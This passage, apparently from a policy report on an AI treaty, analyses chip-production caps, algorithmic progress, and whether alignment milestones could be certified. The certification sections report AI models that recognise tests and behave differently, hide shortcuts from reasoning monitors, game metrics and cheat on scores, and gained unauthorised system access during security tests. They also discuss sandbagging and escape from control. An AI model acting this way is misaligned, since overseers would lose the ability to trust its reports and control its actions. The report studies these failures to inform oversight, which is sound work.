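Part of the growth in computing power comes from better chips rather than more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's accelerators, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20 percent more powerful than three months earlier, a gain that a cap on the number of chips would not have prevented.

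### Performance per wafer

A cap on wafers would allow a similar gain, though a smaller one than the headline speeds of new chips suggest. In its sales data, Epoch AI counts Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, as about 0.32 of an H100. The two chips have dies of nearly the same size, so computing power per wafer also roughly tripled. The next generation, the B200, is 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100, depending on the version, but it uses two large dies instead of one, so computing power per wafer rose only about 15 to 25 percent.

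Performance per wafer rose by about a third a year from the A100 in mid-2020 to the first B200 sales in late 2024. Most of that gain came between the A100 and the H100, when Nvidia also moved to a newer process node. The H100 and B200 use versions of the same node.

New nodes alone would not sustain that rate. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025 and has announced a later node, A14, for 2028. It expects A14 to fit about 20 percent more logic into the same area and run up to 15 percent faster. Together these gains would add about 11 percent a year. The rest would have to come from chip design, such as circuits that work with shorter, less precise numbers.

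On the other hand, counting operations per second can understate how useful new hardware is. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in the world's raw computing power with growth in its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Over the year, raw computing power grew 2.6-fold and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. If those figures are right, each unit of raw computing power could run about 77 percent more agent work by the end of the year. A cap in H100-equivalents, which measure only operations, would not have counted that improvement. The figures cover only one year, and the gap between the two growth rates may narrow once most chips have the newer memory.

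### Software progress

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 9 million chip-hours today would need 3 million next year and 1 million the year after. Researchers usually express this progress as growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

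Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many AI tests on a single scale, so models from different years could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. It estimated progress at about sixfold a year. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), Greenblatt guessed about 4.5-fold. He thought the threefold figure missed gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

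*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives a far higher estimate of how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. A critic replied that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. Comparing later models with inefficient ones makes progress look faster than it was. Three- to sixfold a year seems the most reasonable range, although a country trying to copy an existing model might do better.

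Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

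If each H100 achieves 40 percent of its maximum speed, about 32,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 20 million existing frontier AI chips, so it would be many years before limiting new production could prevent such a run. The forum comment *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips, because clusters too small to attract attention may soon be dangerous. Another commenter noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more computation.

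Limits on training would weaken in the same way. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would exceed that limit a hundredfold. If algorithms improved threefold a year, developers could train an equivalent model within the limit after about four years. If they improved sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half years.

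That is why MIRI's proposals restrict research as well as chips. Article VIII of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website covers research into better ways to create frontier models, better ways to make AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. An international authority would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Enforcing the bans would be much harder than counting chips, because an algorithm can be a few pages of code. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

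### Ten years under a cap

A simple formula shows how much each kind of limit would leave open:

*annual effective compute = wafers × performance per wafer × algorithmic efficiency*

Suppose a treaty freezes the number of wafers used for AI. Each year, performance per wafer rises by 30 percent, slightly below the recent rate, and algorithms improve threefold. The effective compute of each year's new chips then grows by a factor of 3.9 (1.3 × 3) annually, reaching about 800,000 times its starting level after ten years.

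The table compares this with stricter treaties and with faster software progress.

| What the treaty limits | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 3× | 3.9× | 900× | 810,000× |
| Wafers | 6× | 7.8× | 29,000× | 830 million× |
| Total computing power | 3× | 3× | 240× | 59,000× |
| Total computing power | 6× | 6× | 7,800× | 60 million× |
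| Wafers and algorithms | none | 1.3× | 3.7× | 14× |
| Total computing power and algorithms | none | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Capping total computing power instead of wafers makes a fourteenfold difference over ten years, which is worthwhile, but freezing algorithms would matter thousands of times more. The last two rows unrealistically assume that a research ban works perfectly.

These multiples understate a cap's effect because they leave out what would happen without one. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year. A cap on total computing power would reduce that to threefold, so developers would need about 22 months to make the gains they would otherwise make in 12. Ten years of progress under the cap would equal about five and a half years without it. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, a year's gains would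 take about 18 months, and ten years under the cap would equal about six and a half without it.

Under a cap on wafers, a year's gains would take only 18 months, or 16 if algorithms improved sixfold. These delays would be shorter if chip output was going to slow anyway, as seems likely over ten years. So even if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a cap would slow AI development noticeably but not come close to stopping it.

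### Why the ten-year figures are unreliable

The last column of the table is not a forecast. A 59,000-fold gain would let a developer reproduce a 10²⁶-operation model on one H100 in about seven weeks, and the gain at the sixfold rate would cut that to little more than an hour. Both may be possible, but a few years of rapid progress cannot show that algorithms have that much room to improve.

The past rates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and some algorithms help more at larger scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM grows as developers use more computing power. If a cap kept training runs from growing, part of the measured gain might never appear.

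Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how large this effect could be in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests them at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

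Davidson considers the difference small for his question of whether AI systems could improve their own software very rapidly on a fixed set of chips. It would matter more over a ten-year cap, because growth of 3.3-fold a year would lead to a total about 18 times higher than growth of 2.5-fold a year.

Research also needs chips, because researchers must test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. If a cap halved the computing power available for research and labour stayed the same, progress would be 27 percent slower. A threefold yearly gain would become about 2.2-fold, and the gain over ten years would fall from 59,000-fold to about 3,100-fold.

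Only holding research computing power constant would have no such effect in this formula. But if ideas become harder to find, researchers need more and more experiments to keep the same pace, so a freeze would slow them too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take this argument furthest in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on computing power also drives algorithmic progress, and growth in task length is proportional to growth in computing power, so if computing power stopped growing, task length would eventually stop growing too.

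That would make a cap very powerful. But the model assumes that software cannot keep speeding up its own development without more chips, and the possibility that it can is the main threat to a cap. Both trends grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which fits the model but also fits others, because researchers never saw one trend continue while the other stopped.

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could speed up progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli regards this as a reason to limit computing power for research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder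 of Anthropic, expects AI research by AI systems to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

In the extreme case Davidson describes, software progress accelerates even though the hardware stays the same. Whether this happens depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement in AI researchers produces a larger improvement in the next ones, and slows if *r* is below 1, as the easier ideas run out. In Davidson's illustration, the runaway case takes off five to eight months after AI systems take over software research.

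A fabrication cap would make almost no difference in those months, since hardly any of the chips in use would wear out. It would help only if it had begun early enough to keep the stock of chips small. If Whitfill and colleagues are closer to right, a cap could hold AI back for a long time. A record of how algorithms improve when a company's computing power stays fixed would settle the question, but neither side has one. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish data that would help.

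### The effect on chips in use

The formula applies to each year's new chips, but developers use the whole stock. The earlier example of 20 million accelerators assumed that production had been constant for years, but most of the world's AI computing power is very new. If output has grown 2.5-fold a year and each chip lasts five years, about 60 percent of the stock is less than a year old.

Five years is a reasonable assumption, since large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years. The table shows how the world's stock of AI computing power would change under three caps, with the starting stock set to 1.

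| Annual output under the cap | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the last year before the cap | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One-third of that | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

If governments froze output at its current level, the stock would still triple over the next four years, because few chips would wear out and those would be far less powerful than their replacements. To bring the stock back to its starting level after five years, governments would have to cut output by about two-thirds. Even under a complete ban on production, the stock would shrink by only 15 percent in the first three years. It would then fall rapidly as the chips from the boom years wore out.

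In practice the changes would be smoother, because chips don't all fail on their fifth birthday, and slower if owners kept old ones running.

The leading developers could also keep growing even if the total stock of chips were frozen. Epoch AI finds that the top AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing power faster than the world total has grown. A company with 10 percent of the stock could still grow fivefold by raising its share to 50 percent. Other users would have to give up chips, and prices would rise, but the best-funded developers would be most able to pay. Once they held most of the stock, their growth would depend on total production, and the cap would restrict them much more tightly.

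### Would progress jump when the cap ended?

People who oppose pausing AI often argue that developers would keep learning how to build stronger systems during a pause, then apply what they had learned all at once when it ended. The world would then have less time to adapt than if the same progress had come gradually.

This argument applies better to a ban on large training runs than to a fabrication cap, because companies could resume large runs the day the ban ended. Under a fabrication cap alone, developers would use better algorithms as they found them, so there would be much less unused software progress to release when the cap ended.

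Some progress would still build up during the cap. An algorithm that works best at large scale might seem mediocre while chips were scarce and become valuable when they were plentiful again. In an example from Davidson, also with invented numbers, a new design saves only 10 percent in a small run but makes a much larger run four times as efficient. This dependence on scale would make a cap more effective while it lasted, but would also make its end more abrupt.

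Improvements in chip design would also accumulate if the cap limited total computing power but allowed research to continue. After ten years of 30 percent annual gains in computing power per wafer, fabs could reach the cap with about 7 percent of the wafers they originally made. If the cap then ended and they returned to their original wafer output, they would produce about 14 times as much computing power as the cap had allowed.

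A cap on wafers would let those improvements come into use every year, so the jump would be smaller when the cap expired. Negotiators would have to choose between this steady progress and a cap on computing power, which would limit progress more effectively but leave a larger jump at the end. A ban on chip research would avoid this choice if inspectors could enforce it.

### How long rebuilding would take

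Supporters of a cap can reply that chipmakers could not suddenly return to full production. TSMC started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Its first plant in Japan, which makes older types of chip, took a little over two and a half years. After construction, engineers have to install the equipment and tune hundreds of steps until enough chips work. A company that had dismissed its specialists and stopped ordering machines would need time to hire new staff and get new machines.

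The reply is only partly right, because most of the supply chain would never shut down. TSMC would keep most of its leading fabs making phone and computer chips, and could switch some of them back to accelerators within months. It would also keep moving to newer nodes to serve phone and computer makers, unless the treaty prohibited that too.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory would take longer to restore, since AI is almost their only large market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. But the computing power of the chips sold still grew about 2.5-fold a year despite these bottlenecks, which suggests that companies can add packaging and memory capacity fairly quickly. Memory makers can also switch some production between ordinary and high-bandwidth memory. Three years seems a reasonable guess for rebuilding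 the whole chain after a long, strict cap. Rebuilding would take much less time if firms had added capacity in advance because they knew when the cap would end.

The next table combines the two arguments. It assumes that a cap has held total computing power constant, that chips last five years, and that performance per wafer could have risen by 30 percent a year. "Ready" means that fabs and packaging plants return to their original wafer output as soon as the cap ends. "Rebuilding" means that they reach only a third of that output in the first year.

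| Length of cap | Possible gain in performance per wafer | Growth in the stock in the first year after the cap, if plants are ready | Growth if plants need rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7× | 1.5× | 1.05× |
| 10 years | 14× | 3.6× | 1.7× |
| 15 years | 51× | 11× | 4.2× |

For comparison, the world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the most recent year for which Epoch AI has figures. The jump after a five-year cap would be smaller than that, even if every plant was ready. After a ten-year cap, it could be somewhat larger or smaller, depending on how much chipmakers had to rebuild. After a fifteen-year cap, it would be larger whether or not they had to rebuild.

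The stock would still be far smaller than if output had kept growing 2.5-fold a year. But a rapid rise from a low level can also be dangerous, particularly if algorithms have improved so much in the meantime that each new chip can do the work of thousands of today's.

### Terms of 5, 10 and 15 years

A five-year cap is the least exposed to a sudden jump, and forecasts of software progress might still be roughly right when it ends. But it would take effect too late. If governments froze output at its current level, the stock of chips would grow for the first four years and stay level for only one. A five-year term makes sense mainly if governments cut output to a third of its current level or less. Even then, the stock would end the term at about the size it began, and better algorithms could have made it 240 times as effective, or several thousand times at the higher rate.

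If the same freeze lasted ten years, it would keep the stock flat for about six, a considerable improvement for the extra five years. The jump at the end would probably be manageable if governments raised the ceiling in steps. The main uncertainty is how much software progress depends on computing power. If it depends heavily, as Whitfill and colleagues think, the second five years could be the most valuable part of the cap. If AI systems can improve algorithms quickly on the chips they already have, the cap might lose most of its value long before it ended.

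A fifteen-year cap would need a gradual end, because chip designers would have had time to make each wafer about 50 times as productive. It would also need early limits on research. Without them, threefold algorithmic progress each year would make every chip about 14 million times as effective by the final year. The real figure would surely differ, but even if it were a thousand times smaller, the original cap would constrain little.

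## Can anyone certify that an alignment milestone has been met?

If governments tied the end of a cap to a milestone instead of a date, someone would have to judge when AI developers had met it. In 2026, a certifying body could check whether companies followed agreed procedures and measure many known kinds of misbehaviour in existing models. It could not establish that a system far more capable than any yet built would act as intended.

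### Safety cases

A developer seeking certification would probably submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that a model will not sabotage its owner's research, then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can look for the weakest step instead of arguing about whether the system seems safe overall.

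Anthropic has published a risk report in roughly this form. One of its numbered claims is that the model has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out long software tasks. Anthropic also considers whether the model could have skewed this assessment by deliberately doing badly on tests.

A claim like that may not hold for the next model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A developer who had relied on the earlier models' weakness at this would need a new argument.

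The scope of a safety case is easy to overstate. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". It also clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

A safety case's conclusion can be less certain than any of the claims behind it. If the case needs four independent claims to be true, and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, they should be only about 81 percent sure of the conclusion.

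Companies also choose what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi praised Anthropic's August 2026 report for revealing a lot that the company could have kept private, but he assumed that the company had not left out the worst. A certifying body would need the right to see internal records and test the models itself, so that it shouldn't have to make the same assumption.

AI systems may soon produce much of the evidence that a milestone has been met. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that developers who hand alignment research to AI agents could end up with "catastrophically misleading safety cases", even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. The danger is greatest in research that people cannot supervise well, because they may miss the agents' mistakes.

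### Progress on known failures

The best evidence of progress comes from problems that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

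For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If it raised the model from 40 to 85 on a 100-point test, for example, it gained 45 of a possible 60 points and scored 75 percent. Each method was judged on three to five tests at once and scored zero overall unless it improved the model's result on every one.

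Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because they could keep the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

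Governments could therefore write a milestone such as "close 80 percent of the gap on deception" and get a definite answer. But that answer would reveal little about rare failures. The tests averaged about 200 examples each. If a model passed all 200, a certifying body could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would fail on 15,000 of them. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the body would need about three million tests without a failure.

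Side effects are hard to rule out for the same reason. The agents' methods had to preserve general ability, but the check was too imprecise to catch a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out only a collapse in ability. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a certified model might undergo.

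### When a model recognises a test

Test results are useful only if models behave the same way outside the test. In its November 2026 system card (a safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports results from an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal activity into text. On a standard set of coding problems, the text indicated 26 percent of the time that Claude had recognised a test. The figure was 16 percent on safety tests involving destructive coding, and below 1 percent in real conversations.

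A certificate's accuracy would depend on how often the model recognises tests and whether it then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26 percent of tests, the certifying body would measure a failure rate of 0.74 percent, which is a fairly small error. If it recognises 99 percent, the body would measure 0.01 percent and might certify a model whose true failure rate is a hundred times as high.

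Training can make this problem worse. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of recent research, describes models that scored safer on benchmarks after training on text about how evaluations work. Developers train their models on much of the internet, so a published description of a certification test could end up in the training data. The same summary reports that researchers can measure misbehaviour more accurately by replaying real conversations. A certifying body with access to company logs could do this, but it would learn only about the tasks people already give existing models.

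Some failures have no test yet. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning, which could help a model hide things from anyone reading it. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for the ability existed.

### Tools that read internal activity

If models can give answers and written reasoning that hide what they are doing, a certifying body might examine their internal activity instead. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn this activity into text. In an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors were better at finding the cause of the misalignment when they had such a tool.

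Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translated text can contain false claims, and the result depends on which layer of the model the tool reads, as Dubach explains. An auditor who found text suggesting deception would need other evidence to conclude that the model had deceived anyone. Finding no such text would be even weaker evidence that a model was safe.

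A complete account of how a model works would be much stronger evidence, but the leading teams no longer expect one soon. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain models fully to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

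### Asking experts to judge

Where no test exists, a certifying body would have to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred.

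The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Guessing would give 50 percent, and each model's margin of error was about 10 points either way. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

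The human researchers reached 77 percent agreement only under favorable conditions. Before discussion, they agreed just 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly about their answers, and to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues also restricted the set to pairs with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A certifying body could hold discussions too, but it could not limit itself to questions on which experts were likely to agree.

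Experts can miss problems even in finished research with results, which should be easier to judge than a proposal. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run by the Arcadia Impact alignment team in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric. The team discovered the gaming only by analysing the logs.

### When developers train toward the measure

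A milestone creates a reason to improve the measured result, and training can do this without improving the underlying behaviour. Cheng quotes a clear example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), involving a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

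The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

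A rough calculation shows how misleading the words had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. By the end it would have taken 126, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. If a treaty lifted a cap once mentions of shortcuts had fallen by half, this run would have met the milestone.

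Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. AI developers take it seriously, and Anthropic's April risk update has a section on it. The problem could also affect tools that read a model's internal activity. If developers rewarded a model for internal activity that these tools translated into harmless text, the model might learn to produce such activity while still misbehaving.

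A certifying body should use several kinds of test, because Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised only one test did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere. It could publish the types of behaviour it measures and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. It should also limit how often a developer can resubmit a model. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

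### Why uranium is easier to measure

Nuclear inspectors can directly measure the material that makes a bomb possible. They can weigh uranium and use radiation detectors to estimate how much of it is uranium-235, and both numbers help determine how soon a country could have enough for a bomb. A country can hide uranium or lie about it, but uranium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

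Small errors in counting centrifuges also have small effects. If inspectors overlooked one IR-1 in a plant with 5,060, Iran's twelve-month breakout time would be less than two hours shorter than they thought. But overlooking one kind of misbehaviour in an AI model could invalidate the whole certificate.

The deal's 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium would have meant the same thing in 2030 as in 2016, but AI tests become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions on dangerous biology no longer provide useful information about new models. A certifying body would have to keep replacing its tests, which would make it hard to tell whether a pass in 2035 was as demanding as a pass in 2027.

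The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges because it lost access. More access would also help inspectors of AI systems, but even with access to every file and chip, they could still disagree about how a model would behave in a situation nobody had tested. The closest nuclear equivalent is the IAEA's "broader conclusion" about a state, which also requires inspectors to judge that something is absent, in this case undeclared nuclear material and activities.

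### What a treaty could check now

The milestones that governments might write into a treaty differ widely in how well anyone could check them.

| Milestone | What a certifying body could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Whether developers monitor training, keep logs and admit outside testers | Whether the procedures would catch a serious failure |
| Agreed tests | Failure rates of existing models on hidden tests | Rare or unlisted failures, and models that recognise tests |
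| Track record | Whether known incidents become rarer over several years | Unreported incidents, and how stronger models would behave |
| Assurance about superintelligence | Results from weaker systems | Whether those results would still apply |

Companies already set themselves some checkable goals. In February 2026 Anthropic planned an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists January 2027 as the target date and a report comparing the two sets of findings as the test. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. It chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. A treaty could copy this format but would need someone else to judge the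 result. Cheng points out that Anthropic's roadmap has no goal for alignment.

Shared tests are technically possible too. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran the same simulations of harmful behaviour on models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026). A US-China agreement could use similar tests, although each government would probably want a say in designing them.

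A track record is harder for a developer to fake than a test score, and the record for 2026 would not meet a strict standard. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A setup error had given the models internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards, but identifying them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

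None of this evidence extends far beyond existing systems. Chen and colleagues had one Claude model, Sonnet 5, train an early version of a stronger one, Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Sonnet 5 had also trained the early version to do well on the same automated audit that produced the final score.

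A certifying body could perhaps approve one small step at a time, using each generation of models as evidence about the next. This would fail if a dangerous behaviour appeared only once a model was capable enough to succeed at it. For example, a model that cannot escape its developers' control provides little evidence about whether a stronger one would escape if it could. MIRI's proposed condition is that experts agree on how to align superintelligence. For now, that agreement would depend on predictions about a system that nobody can test.
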